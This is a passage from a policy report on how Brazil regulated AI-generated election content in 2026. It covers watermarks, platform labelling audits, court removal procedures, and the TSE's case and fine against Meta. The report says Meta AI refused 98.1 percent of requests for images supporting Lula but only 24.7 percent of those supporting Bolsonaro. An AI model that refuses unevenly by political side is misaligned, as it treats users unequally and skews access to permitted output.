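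OpenAI told the TSE that it puts C2PA records and SynthID on compatible images from ChatGPT, and an inaudible SynthID mark on compatible audio. It called this machine-readable data its main way of identifying synthetic content under the court's ordinance. A voter looking at one of these images therefore sees no notice unless a campaign or platform adds one. Text gets no mark, so a fake news article written by ChatGPT carries no origin data.

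The campaign's own declaration is another safeguard for paid content. Brazil requires platforms that sell political boosting to provide a field for this declaration. Meta's *Eleições 2026 Inteligência Artificial* (2026), a guide for campaigns, tells advertisers to indicate which photorealistic images, video or audio they created or altered digitally. Meta then shows "AI info" near the payer's name and records the disclosure in its public advertising library. It rejects advertisements it finds in breach and may penalise repeat offenders. However, the declaration is attached to the advertisement, so it is lost when someone copies the clip and posts it for free.

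YouTube asks for a declaration on unpaid videos too. In its compliance plan, Google gave examples of what creators must disclose, including a realistic scene of hospital workers turning away patients when this never happened. If creators consistently fail to disclose, YouTube may label their videos itself, remove them or suspend the creators from its revenue-sharing programme. Someone posting from a new anonymous account has little to lose, since the account earns no revenue.

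Platforms can also run classifiers, which estimate from the content itself whether AI made it. Google told the TSE that YouTube applies labels automatically when it finds C2PA metadata, when a creator uses YouTube's own AI tools, or when its internal systems detect AI. Classifiers work even if the generator doesn't mark its output, so they can catch a video made with an open-weight model on someone's laptop, but they can also mislabel a real speech. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that offered appeals against wrong AI labels.

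| Mark | Who adds it | Who must read it in Brazil | What removes or defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Developers that support the standard | No one; some platforms do so voluntarily | Screenshots, editing, re-encoding, most platform uploads |
| Invisible watermark (SynthID) | Google, OpenAI and others that adopt it | No one | Heavy editing or a deliberate attack |
| Declaration when boosting | The campaign or its agency | The platform must provide the field | A false answer, or reposting without payment |
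| Classifier's label | The platform | No one has to run a classifier | A fake the software misses |

### Following one picture to a voter

Suppose the volunteer gives up on the video and asks ChatGPT for a photorealistic picture of the rival padlocking a hospital. OpenAI's filters should block the request, but if they don't, the picture will come with both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark.

OpenAI added these marks though no Brazilian rule required it to. Before the July ordinance, Neisser, the electoral lawyer, told The Rio Times that the rules barely addressed the companies building these systems. If users, courts and even the Federal Police struggle to identify a fake, he asked, "how can we expect Instagram to detect it?" The ordinance now requires large developers to describe their labelling, but it sets no minimum. A small company whose generator adds no marks breaks no Brazilian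 rule. European law is stricter on this point.

The volunteer crops the picture, adds a caption in a phone app and saves it. This probably removes the C2PA record but probably leaves the watermark. Article 9-B requires a visible notice but does not require anyone to preserve the developer's mark, so the legal result is the same whether the volunteer loses the record by accident or strips it on purpose.

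Responsibility is less clear once the content is uploaded to Instagram. Meta says it may label such posts automatically, including those made with other companies' tools, but that whoever is responsible for the propaganda has the duty to disclose. Under article 9-E, Meta can be liable if it leaves unlabelled synthetic propaganda online, yet no rule requires it to look for the watermark that would identify it. This discourages platforms from looking, because a platform that never checked has a better excuse than one that read the watermark and did nothing, which a judge can say knew.

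An automatic "AI info" label would not make the campaign compliant either, because Article 9-B requires the notice to name the technology and the label doesn't.

Next, a supporter saves the picture from Instagram and posts it on another network. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded AI files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them. The platforms had stripped most of the metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's detectors could still find their own marks. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. Brazil's rules do not require the first platform to pass its label on to the second.

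Someone then forwards the picture to a family group on WhatsApp. According to The Rio Times, WhatsApp and Telegram are the main channels for political content in Brazil. The propaganda rules exempt private messages, so neither the sender nor WhatsApp has to keep the label.

A suspicious aunt in that group can only try OpenAI's public tool, which checks images and audio for the company's marks and might still find the watermark. But she has to guess which company made the picture, and a negative result proves little. In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for such tools at thirteen companies with AI generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one detector recognised every image its own company's generator made.

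### How often platforms show a label

In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). On 21 September, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 59 uploads using 17 files from ten generators, and the platforms labelled 36 of the uploads, or 61 percent.

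| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Many failures in March happened because companies were writing and reading different formats, according to *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) by IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry. Labels could therefore go missing even when nobody had tampered with the file. Meta put its AI flag in ordinary photo metadata, which LinkedIn didn't read. Instagram seemed to read that flag but not C2PA. Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's.

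Instagram had probably begun to read C2PA by September, since it labelled the files from both OpenAI and Google. But the two audits used different files and methods, and Indicator found that even the upload device affected the result. The September figures also come from one account on one day.

OpenAI's two files in that test had all the origin data the company had promised the TSE for its images. Instagram and X labelled both files, and TikTok labelled neither. YouTube, where only the video was tested, did not label it. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA. Voters may therefore see no label even when a developer has attached the data it promised.

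These uploads were an easy test because the testers left the files intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied ordinary posts, collecting 10,722 in late August and examining 500 by hand. Searches for terms linked to public risks, such as "war" and "trump", produced 400 of the 500, and 43 of those 400 were deepfakes. Their definition, taken from European guidelines, includes realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. Only 14 of the 43, or 33 percent, had a platform label. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

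The researchers counted only fakes they could recognise, so there were probably more. Labels were also not always easy to see. In the full collection, 40 percent of labels on Instagram and 18 percent on YouTube appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

X labelled 1 percent of the posts that the researchers found by searching for risk-related terms. Nobody knows how many of those posts were synthetic, so this figure doesn't measure how many fakes X missed. X Brasil had listed "Made with AI" labels among the controls that reduced its risk from electoral deepfakes to "low", but a month later X labelled fewer than half of the test files.

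YouTube has introduced one protection that doesn't depend on marks, called Likeness ID. Candidates enrol by submitting a face scan and an identity document. Google says the system scans new uploads for their faces and notifies them of matches in AI-generated videos, so they can request removal. A candidate for governor with a press team will probably sign up, but a first-time candidate for state deputy may never hear of it. Likeness ID also covers only YouTube, and it can't detect a cloned voice played over a picture of a hospital, because there is no face to match.

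### What labels do to viewers

People believe content less when it carries an AI label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirmed this for text in an experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults. The effect did not differ significantly between text that argued for one side and text that presented both. The label had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy.

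Whether that helps voters depends on what else is in their feed. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which participants saw true and false claims illustrated with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also made participants more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images and more receptive to false claims with human-made ones. In the hospital example, a label would make voters less likely to believe the fake, but also less likely to believe an accurate leaflet with a labelled AI illustration, and more likely to believe an old photograph with a false caption.

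Some earlier research could not have detected these side effects. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) notes that one experiment used only images that were both AI-generated and misleading. Because the test included no other images, any general loss of trust would count as a success.

When some items carry labels, unlabelled ones can seem more credible, which is called the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), reviewing research on warnings, reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. This is a serious problem when platforms label one deepfake in three, because the other two may look more trustworthy than they would with no labels. The experiments don't establish whether that harm outweighs the benefit of labelling the first, so partial labelling may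 not be better than none.

Different wording could make labels more effective. *Unspectacular Feed* also describes a comparison between labels that state how a post was made and labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but a bare AI label had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Warnings about harm were better at discouraging sharing. Brazil's mandatory notice states only how the content was made, and no campaign will label its own advertisement "misleading", so someone else, such as a court or a fact-checker, has to make that judgment. Meta already uses fact-checkers this way and won't run advertisements they have rated "Altered".

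None of these experiments measured what viewers thought of a candidate afterwards, which is what a campaign cares about most. A voter could accept that the rival never padlocked a hospital and still like her a little less. The nearest evidence is a 2026 study by Clark and Lewandowsky, cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which deepfake videos continued to influence people despite transparency warnings.

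This evidence supports requiring labels on realistic AI content, but only as a modest protection. Labels inform viewers if campaigns comply, and a missing label gives a judge a simple reason to remove a fake. The case for labelling every AI image, as Brazil does with few exceptions, is weaker because viewers then trust honest material less. Exempting obvious cartoons and illustrations would reduce this loss of trust.

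The evidence also gives some support to banning realistic fakes that attribute false words or acts to a real person, since a label may not undo the damage. It does not justify banning a labelled avatar that reads a candidate's own speech with her permission, because there is no false claim for viewers to go on believing.

Brazil's blackout window is harder to defend on these grounds, because the experiments give no reason to think labels work worse in the last 72 hours before a vote. A better argument is that there is too little time to correct a lie, but this applies mainly to unlabelled fakes, which were already illegal. The ban does make enforcement simpler, since a platform can remove any new synthetic clip of a candidate without judging its label. It could also backfire if voters who have heard that AI clips are forbidden that weekend become more inclined to believe one that reaches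 them on WhatsApp.

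## From complaint to removal, and how long it takes

If a platform misses an illegal synthetic video or decides it is lawful, somebody has to ask a judge to order its removal. They usually file a summary action, a fast lawsuit about propaganda, under article 96 of the Elections Law. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.608* (2019) sets out the procedure.

### Who can complain and what they must file

Parties, party federations, coalitions, candidates and electoral prosecutors can bring this action. Ordinary voters cannot, but they can report illegal propaganda through Pardal, a phone app that the TSE approved for the 2026 election, according to Correio Braziliense. A prosecutor or judge then has to take up the report.

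In a general election, each court assigns three of its substitute members to hear these complaints. The rival in the invented hospital case would go to one of the three at her state's regional court. Her lawyers need the post's web address and proof that the person they accuse posted it. They don't have that proof, because the volunteer used an anonymous account. They can still file against whoever is responsible if they give the judge the details needed to identify that person and ask for urgent steps to do so. If they don't ask for those steps, the judge rejects the complaint.

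A removal order must also contain the address of the specific content, or it is void. An Instagram post has such an address, but a clip in a family's WhatsApp group has no public one. Complaints about private groups also tend to fail because the messages may not count as electoral propaganda. The TSE's *Informativo de Jurisprudência* (2026) reports that in June, more than a year and a half after the 2024 election, the court unanimously upheld a decision clearing two voters accused of negative propaganda against the woman elected mayor of Várzea Grande, in Mato Grosso. The regional court had held that a message in a private group, even one with many members, is not electoral propaganda in itself.

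### The deadlines

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Judge rules on a request for urgent removal | No fixed limit |
| Court notifies the platform of an urgent order | Between 8 a.m. and midnight |
| Platform removes the content | Set by the judge, at least 24 hours |
| Accused person files a defence | 2 days |
| Prosecutor gives an opinion | 1 day |
| Judge decides the case | 1 day |
| Loser appeals, in municipal elections | 1 day, then 1 day for the reply |

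From 15 August of an election year, these deadlines run through weekends and holidays. The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.756* (2026) also let courts send ordinary notices from 8 a.m. instead of 10 a.m.

When a video is spreading, the urgent order matters far more than the final decision. The judge can issue it before hearing from the person who posted the video, if the complaint looks well founded and delay would cause harm. Neither side can appeal the order immediately, and the accused can only ask the judge to reconsider it when deciding the case. In the presidential race, the justice who issued the order may submit it to the full TSE for approval, as happened in both of the main cases below.

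By 20 July, platforms must give the electoral courts the name of a legal representative, an email address and a mobile number with a messaging app, so that the courts know whom to notify. If a platform doesn't, the court can deliver the notice to the front desk at its headquarters, and the notice counts from that moment.

Suppose the volunteer posts the hospital video at 6 p.m. on a Tuesday. The rival's lawyers file at noon on Wednesday, the judge orders removal at 6 p.m., and Instagram receives the order an hour later. If the judge allows the minimum 24 hours and Instagram uses all of it, the video comes down at 7 p.m. on Thursday, after 49 hours online. Everyone has acted quickly and met their deadlines. If the volunteer had posted it at 6 p.m. on the Friday before a Sunday vote, the same process would have ended after the polls closed.

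Nearly half of those 49 hours come from the minimum time to comply that the TSE guarantees platforms. That minimum is hard to reconcile with article 9-E, which makes platforms liable if they don't remove an illegal deepfake immediately, even without an order. Instagram could therefore obey the judge and still be liable for leaving the video up. The minimum makes more sense for content whose illegality is debatable, since the company's lawyers need time to read the order and find the post.

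The 24-hour minimum dates from December 2021. Between the two rounds of the 2022 election, the TSE issued a resolution that let it cut this to two hours for falsehoods about the integrity of the vote, and to one hour in the days around polling day. The resolution also let the court's president extend a decision by the full court to identical content elsewhere. It was a response to claims of rigged voting machines and did not cover falsehoods on other subjects, such as a candidate's plans for hospitals.

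### The football video of June 2026

The case of the AI football match between Lula's team and Flávio Bolsonaro's shows how the procedure worked for a real video. The TSE ruling gives these details:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Known audience |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June | Lindbergh Farias posted the video on Instagram | About 727,000 followers |
| Not given | The Liberal Party asked for its removal | 30,600 views, 2,487 likes, 283 shares and 448 comments |
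| Not given | André Mendonça ordered Farias to stop reposting it without a label and Instagram to remove it within 24 hours | Not given |
| 14 August | The full court upheld the order | Not given |

The full court upheld the order 62 days after Farias posted the video. Mendonça had issued the order earlier, and Instagram may have removed the video well before 14 August, but the ruling doesn't record when either happened, so it doesn't show how long the video stayed up. The court could easily fix this by stating in every removal decision when the content went online, when the complaint arrived, when the judge ruled and when the platform complied.

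The case also began before 15 August, when deadlines did not yet run through weekends. A similar complaint in October should have moved faster.

By the time the party complained, the number of views equaled about 4 percent of Farias's followers. This was a modest audience compared with the median of 160,000 views for the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on four platforms that August. Mendonça nonetheless cited the tens of thousands of views as evidence that delay would be harmful. That creates an awkward incentive for complainants, because it is best to stop a video when it has only 200 views, but they then have little evidence of urgency. By the time it has 30,000 and they can show that it is spreading, no order can undo those views.

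A specialist interviewed by Correio Braziliense said that false content often spreads faster than institutions can respond, and called for quicker mechanisms and closer technical cooperation with platforms. The hospital example supports this, since two days is a long time for a video that people begin copying within an hour. But removal within two days may still stop much of a slower campaign, such as a paid advertisement scheduled to run for a week.

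### Copies, alerts and repeat offenders

The Liberal Party asked Mendonça to have the video removed across Meta's services, not just from one post, and to warn other platforms about it. It also asked him to order automatic blocking by hash, a digital fingerprint that lets software recognise a file it has seen before.

Mendonça refused all three requests for the time being. His order covered one Instagram address and any substantially equivalent repost by Farias himself. To have other people's copies removed, the party would have to return with the addresses of those copies, or show that people were spreading them in a coordinated way or trying to get around the order. He reasoned that a broad automatic block could also catch political criticism, news reports and discussion of the case.

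The duplicate-removal duty, which the TSE added to article 9-E in March, takes the opposite approach by requiring a platform that knows of a removal order to take down copies during the electoral period without waiting for a new order. If a judge had ordered the removal of the hospital video in September, Instagram would have had to remove other users' copies even if the order listed only one address. Mendonça issued his order, and the full court upheld it, before the official campaign opened on 16 August, so the case doesn't show how judges applied the duty during the campaign.

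The duty suits the hospital video better than the football video. Nearly every copy of the hospital video is illegal, except perhaps in a news report that exposes the fake. In Mendonça's view, the football video was illegal because it was realistic and had no label, so a copy with the proper notice would be lawful. Software that tolerates small edits would remove the labelled copy too. Matching only exact files would avoid this, but it would also miss an illegal copy that someone had cropped. A person has to check the doubtful matches, which takes longer than "immediately" allows.

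The TSE also tries to keep judges from having to rule on the same falsehood repeatedly. In July, the TSE (2026) announced a public repository of its decisions on electoral disinformation. The 2026 rules require judges to consult the repository and follow the TSE's collective decisions when they act without a complaint against serious falsehoods about the voting system, the electoral courts or other essential parts of the process. If the full court has already ruled on a story about tampered voting machines, a judge in a small town doesn't need to investigate it again. The repository saves less time on lies about candidates, which are usually new and often local.

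SIADE, the TSE's alert system, can be faster than either of these because it needs no lawsuit. But an alert is not a judge's order and carries no daily fine, so a platform may leave a post up unless article 9-D already requires it to remove the post.

The TSE added another remedy in 2026 for accounts that keep posting illegal material. Judges can order the removal of a whole profile if its user is proven to be fake, anonymous or automated and repeatedly breaks the rules, according to MPF's *Desinformação e uso de IA nas eleições 2026*. A candidate then doesn't have to seek the removal of each post separately. However, proving the case will often take longer than removing a single video, and the person behind the account can open a new one in minutes.

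### How many cases the courts received

By 1 October 2026, three days before the first round, Brazil's electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and irregular digital propaganda, up from about 3,400 in the same period of 2022. Spagnuolo (2026), in *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026*, found that these made up 11.4 percent of all cases in the 2026 election cycle, up from 4.1 percent.

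Those percentages imply that the courts received about 84,000 cases in 2026 and 83,000 in 2022. The total barely changed, but a much larger share of cases concerned what people posted and promoted online. That is more manageable than the near-tripling suggests, although digital cases may be harder to decide or more urgent than the ones they replaced.

Most of the 9,571 cases concern irregular propaganda on social networks and elsewhere on the internet, including improper boosting, so the total is not a count of deepfakes. It could include a case against a candidate who paid to promote an ordinary photograph from the wrong account. The figure also counts lawsuits rather than posts. One lawsuit can cover hundreds of posts, and many illegal posts never lead to one.

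The other widely reported figure, 804, covers only the presidential race. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) describes these as technology-related actions registered at the TSE by 21 October, four days before the runoff. The comparable totals were 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018. The figure is a running total, although the headline could be read as counting only actions filed in the final stretch. It also includes disputes over matters such as which WhatsApp channels belong to a campaign. Some of the 804 are probably also among the 9,571, so adding the two figures would count those actions twice.

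If all 804 had arrived after the official campaign began on 16 August, the TSE would have received an average of 12 a day. A court can handle that many removal requests if each concerns a single post, but the load is heavy if several resemble the complaint against Meta, which raised questions about recommendation systems, advertising and a chatbot.

An illegal campaign video may be taken down within days, but a case that could remove someone from office may take years. By late October the TSE had 12 pending investigations into possible abuse of power, which need much more evidence than a removal request. Lawyers close to the campaigns told Meio News that they expected judgments closer to the 2030 election.

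### The case against Meta

During the runoff, Lula's coalition filed a complaint that tested the limits of a summary action. The coalition accused Meta of restricting the reach of posts by Lula and his supporters and of neglecting its duties on advertising, fake profiles and synthetic content.

The coalition pointed to Instagram videos that showed more likes than views on 7 October. Meta had also temporarily blocked the campaign's advertising account. In the coalition's tests, the chatbot Meta AI refused to make images supporting Lula but made similar ones for Flávio Bolsonaro. The coalition also cited studies by the Instituto Democracia em Xeque and the fact-checking agency Lupa on automated profiles and unlabelled synthetic content.

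Meta blamed technical faults, according to *TSE exige tratamento igualitário a Lula e Flávio nas redes da Meta* (Abrão, 2026). It said an error in counting views had affected creators in more than 100 countries, and that Lula's posts had kept an above-average reach. It also said an automated mistake had blocked the advertising account, and that it had corrected the mistake in a little over an hour.

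On Thursday 15 October, ten days before the vote, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze granted part of the coalition's request. He issued 17 orders, with a fine of R$500,000 for each day of noncompliance. The full court upheld them unanimously the next day (Borges, 2026, *TSE referenda liminar de Bellizze e manda Meta dar tratamento igualitário*).

Meta had to stop reducing the reach of political content except under electoral rules, court orders or published policies that it applied equally. A person had to review any automated restriction on either candidate's advertising account within two hours. Meta had 24 hours to suspend electoral advertisements bought by anyone other than candidates, parties or their alliances, and to finish investigating 255 suspected fake profiles.

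Several orders dealt with AI. Meta had 48 hours to check the labelling of 1,204 posts. It also had to fix its labelling system and take down new synthetic content during the blackout window. Meta AI had to treat Lula and Bolsonaro identically and produce no propaganda for or against either.

Bellizze refused to make Meta restore the unpaid reach that Lula said he had lost. He held that electoral law guarantees candidates the same rules but not the same audience. This was a sensible limit, because nobody can know how many people would have watched a given video without the alleged interference. Paid promotion was easier to measure, and Meta had until 21 October to deliver the advertising that the campaign had bought but not received.

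Meta missed its initial 72-hour deadline, according to O Dia's *TSE dá 24 horas para Meta dar informações sobre igualdade de campanhas* (2026). On the night of Sunday 18 October, Bellizze rejected Meta's report, which listed moderation measures with English terms and Pacific times. Meta said that about 70 percent of the entries came from court orders, but he could not check this because the company hadn't marked which ones. He gave Meta 24 hours to prove, in Portuguese, that it had complied with 11 items, or the fine would double to R$1 million a day. Macia (2026), in *Ministro do TSE dá 24 horas para Meta comprovar igualdade entre candidatos*, reported that he also let Bolsonaro join the case as an interested third party, but not widen its scope.

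**The ruling.** The court decided the case on 10 November, 16 days after the runoff. Bellizze's vote, in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, assessed Meta's compliance order by order:

| Finding | What the orders concerned |
|---|---|
| Met | Limiting the exclusion from recommendations to candidates' official profiles; lifting restrictions on the campaign's advertising account; delivering the missing paid promotion; checking the labels on the 1,204 posts |
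| Met late | Suspending unauthorised advertisements; investigating the 255 profiles; supplying information on third-party accounts |
| Partly met or not proven | Not reducing the reach of political content; human review of advertising restrictions; full records of suspended advertisements; switching off boosting on time; fixing the labelling system; equal treatment by Meta AI; reporting on complaint channels; technical data on reach and filters |
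| Not met | Reporting within 48 hours on the measures Meta had taken |

Bellizze set the fine at R$7.5 million, for three days at R$500,000 and six at R$1 million. All seven justices agreed. Macia (2026) reported in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* that they refused the coalition's requests for R$10 million and for Meta to be punished for contempt.

Bellizze based the fine on Meta's delays, incomplete compliance and lack of transparency. The court did not find that Meta had deliberately favoured Bolsonaro. Bellizze wrote that such a finding would need strong proof of intent, which a summary action cannot produce because it allows neither expert examination nor complex technical evidence. Meta's lawyers called the accusations of favouritism false and unfounded. The company argued that the outside studies had ignored repeated views and differences between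 the two campaigns' digital strategies.

Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, reported that the court would keep investigating whether Meta had favoured a candidate, with no date for a final judgment. Examining the algorithms properly will require a different kind of action. The public will find the investigation hard to follow because the justices kept Meta's technical documents sealed. Lula's campaign may see Meta's other evidence of compliance, but it can read some of those files only at the court and may not copy them.

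Meta's own data showed that, before the company made corrections, Meta AI had refused 98.1 percent of requests for images supporting Lula and 24.7 percent of those supporting Bolsonaro. A gap that large is unlikely to be random, but it could have an innocent cause, such as a filter that recognised the president's name more reliably than his rival's. Bellizze accepted that Meta had acted to narrow the gap but found no proof that the two kinds of request were now treated identically.

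The coalition presented the refusals as a disadvantage to Lula. But the order also barred Meta AI from making propaganda for anyone, and by that standard its treatment of Lula was close to correct. Its larger failure was fulfilling about three-quarters of the requests for pro-Bolsonaro images. If Meta had removed the filters on Lula's name, it would have treated the candidates more equally but violated the propaganda ban more often.

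The case also shows how the TSE can enforce duties that have no penalty of their own, such as those in article 9-D, on which Bellizze based the orders. He turned them into specific instructions with deadlines, so he could punish Meta for disobeying. This gives the court some power over AI developers as well as platforms, but only after someone has complained and a judge has ruled. Meta paid nothing for what Meta AI did before 15 October, and R$7.5 million is a small amount for a company of its size.

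The orders only partly protected the runoff. The campaign got its advertising account and paid promotion back before the vote, but when the court imposed the fine, voters and rival parties still had no reliable way to know whether Meta was treating the candidates equally. Bellizze had also asked the court's president to consider special supervision of Meta's compliance plan. Regular tests of Meta AI under that plan could have revealed the difference in refusals before the runoff began.

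### What an AI developer could supply within hours

A developer can help a judge determine whether AI made a file and who asked for it, questions the platform often can't answer.

The first can take minutes. OpenAI and Google can check a file for their own watermarks. A positive result is strong evidence that the company's tool made or altered the file, but a negative result is inconclusive. In the football case, Mendonça relied on his own preliminary viewing and wrote of the "apparent" use of AI. This was probably enough for a match that obviously never took place. A plausible speech about closing hospitals is much harder to judge by eye, and finding a watermark would give the judge a firm basis for an urgent order.

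Finding the customer takes longer. A watermark may identify the company but not the account. The developer would then have to compare the video with its stored outputs, if it kept any. If it finds a match, it can supply the account's contact details, the time of the request and the prompt. Instagram's records might lead to the volunteer, but only the prompt would show that the volunteer typed the false announcement word for word. The developer's records would also protect someone who had reposted the video without knowing how it was made.

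Judges appear to have the power to request information from AI developers, because the TSE's procedural rules let them send orders to application providers that are not parties to the case, a category that includes consumer AI services. Under the same rules, a complainant can request urgent steps to identify an unknown author. Brazil's 2014 internet law requires commercial application providers to keep access logs for six months and to release them under a court order. It is less certain that a developer based abroad would comply in time.

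The court did not put these questions to an outside AI developer in either case. Mendonça's order went to Farias and Instagram, and the ruling doesn't name the tool that made the football video. Bellizze demanded information about an AI tool, but it belonged to Meta, the company already before him. He wanted to know how the tool treated the two candidates rather than who had made a particular image.

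Before the 2028 municipal elections, the electoral courts could make it routine to ask AI developers to check disputed videos for their own marks. When a complaint alleges that a video was made with AI, the judge could send the file to the largest developers the same day. If one finds its mark, the judge could order it to preserve the account records and hand them over. The judge could have the video removed before the developers reply, and use the records later to help establish who should pay the fine.

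## Removal of lawful political speech

Courts and platforms that remove fakes quickly will also remove some lawful posts by mistake. Under Article 9-E of the TSE's resolution, a platform such as Instagram shares liability with the person who posted an illegal deepfake if it leaves the deepfake up during the electoral period. The resolution sets no penalty for removing lawful satire, and the satirist will probably complain on another network and not pursue the matter. A cautious compliance department will therefore remove some posts that it believes are probably lawful.

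### How many lawful posts a platform might remove

Suppose a platform checks a hypothetical million political posts during a campaign, and 1 percent of them break the rules on synthetic content. Suppose also that its software catches 90 percent of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful ones. The software would then flag 9,000 unlawful posts and 49,500 lawful ones, so a platform that removed everything flagged would take down 5.5 lawful posts for each unlawful one.

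| Posts that break the rules | Lawful posts wrongly flagged | Unlawful posts removed | Lawful posts removed | Lawful removals per unlawful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 55.5 |
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 0.5 |

When violations are rarer, the software flags more lawful posts for each violation it catches, even if its error rates stay the same. Nobody knows what share of posts in Brazil violate electoral law. Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfakes in about 11 percent of the posts returned by searches for risk-related terms, but an ordinary feed should contain a smaller share, and not every deepfake breaks electoral law.

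A person could check each flagged post before the platform removes it, but the platform may have little reason to pay for that. For example, it might expect to lose an average of R$19 for each unlawful post it leaves up (most never lead to a lawsuit) and R$1 for each lawful post it removes. In the 1 percent and 5 percent case, only 15 percent of flagged posts are unlawful, so leaving one up costs the platform an expected R$2.92, while removing it costs about 85 centavos. Even a perfect human check would save only those 85 centavos, so it would not be worth R$2 a post. With these costs, the platform minimizes its expected losses by removing any post with more than a 5 percent chance of being unlawful.

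Real platforms also have reasons to keep posts up, since political fights hold users' attention. The labelling audits of 2026 suggest that platforms are more neglectful than overzealous, and a platform cannot wrongly remove a post it never notices.

The pressure to remove a post is strongest after someone complains about it. Candidates and parties have their own reporting channel, so lawful posts that annoy candidates are probably the most at risk.

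### The blackout window

An Argentine case supports Nunes Marques's argument that the blackout window keeps out last-minute surprises. Hours before the 2025 legislative election in the city of Buenos Aires, a fake AI video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his ally Silvia Lospennato had withdrawn and asking people to vote for her opponent, Manuel Adorni. A correction is unlikely to reach everyone in a few hours.

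However, that video would be illegal in Brazil on any day of the year. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (a joint note by Artigo 19 and the Brazilian research groups IRIS and Aláfia Lab), Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) presumed that the TSE had the Argentine fake in mind. They pointed out that the deepfake ban already covered such videos, and suspected that the blackout might add nothing.

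The TSE's September definition limits deepfakes to realistic audio or video. The blackout does therefore cover additional material, but most of it deceives nobody, such as labelled cartoons and obvious caricatures. The blackout has little effect on paid advertisements, because a 2024 rule already bans boosting campaign material from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, so the new burden falls mainly on people who post for free.

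The paragraph has no exception for satire, news or fact-checking, and it covers reposting. Read literally, it would bar a newspaper from showing readers a new fake on the Saturday in order to expose it. A judge would probably excuse the newspaper, but a platform's filter may not distinguish exposing a fake from spreading it.

During the public consultation in January 2026, one contributor proposed a narrower rule to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral. It would have banned new synthetic audiovisual content that simulates a candidate's face or voice, from 72 hours before the vote until 48 hours after. The court marked the proposal, which had several other parts, as partly accepted. The final rule ends a day earlier but also covers still images and public figures who aren't candidates. A ban on new realistic fakes of candidates, with an exception for reporting, would have been enough to stop a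 Brazilian copy of the Macri video.

### Joint liability without a court order

When Nunes Marques presented the 2026 changes to the TSE, he said they were not meant to threaten campaigns or dampen competition for votes. He wanted freer campaigning in streets and squares, which algorithms cannot manipulate, and firm limits online. Joint liability fits that view, since a platform's own systems help determine how far a fake spreads. The need for speed is an even better reason for joint liability, because near polling day a platform that waited for a court order would often act after the vote.

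Boselli and colleagues object partly to the drafting of Article 9-E, which does not say when "immediately" begins. The item on copies says the platform needs no new court order, which could imply that it does need a court order for everything else on the list. That reading would take away most of the incentive to over-remove, but a company cannot safely rely on it unless the TSE adopts it.

The three groups also compared the article with the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platform liability. For the gravest content, the Court made platforms liable for systemic failures to prevent or remove it, not for each isolated post. The TSE's article contains no such limit. The groups also wanted the electoral courts to adopt another part of the ruling by requiring a specific court order before a platform must remove criticism of a candidate, however unpleasant.

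These critics support regulation. They had asked the TSE for rules on AI services as sources of electoral information and welcomed the ban on voting advice. They also argued that the older requirement of a court order for boosted posts protects democracy too little. They object that a company cannot tell which of the resolution's several liability rules applies.

Another proposal in the consultation would have spared a platform from joint liability if there was reasonable doubt about a post after a complaint. The platform would have had to take adequate preventive measures and remove the post once the doubt ended or a judge ruled. While the doubt lasted, it could have labelled the post or limited its reach. Complaints would have had to cite the provision at issue and include evidence. The argument for the proposal was that private companies should not have to do a judge's work. The Tribunal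 Superior Eleitoral leaves most contributors unnamed in its published table, so it is unclear whether a platform wrote the proposal, though it would have served platforms' interests.

The court rejected it without giving reasons, possibly because the most dangerous fakes are the convincing ones, and a platform could nearly always claim reasonable doubt about those. Instagram, for example, cannot know whether a candidate promised to close hospitals. But the option of labelling a disputed video or slowing its spread until a judge decided would have been worth keeping, because it does less damage than removal if the platform guesses wrong.

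### The shifted burden of proof

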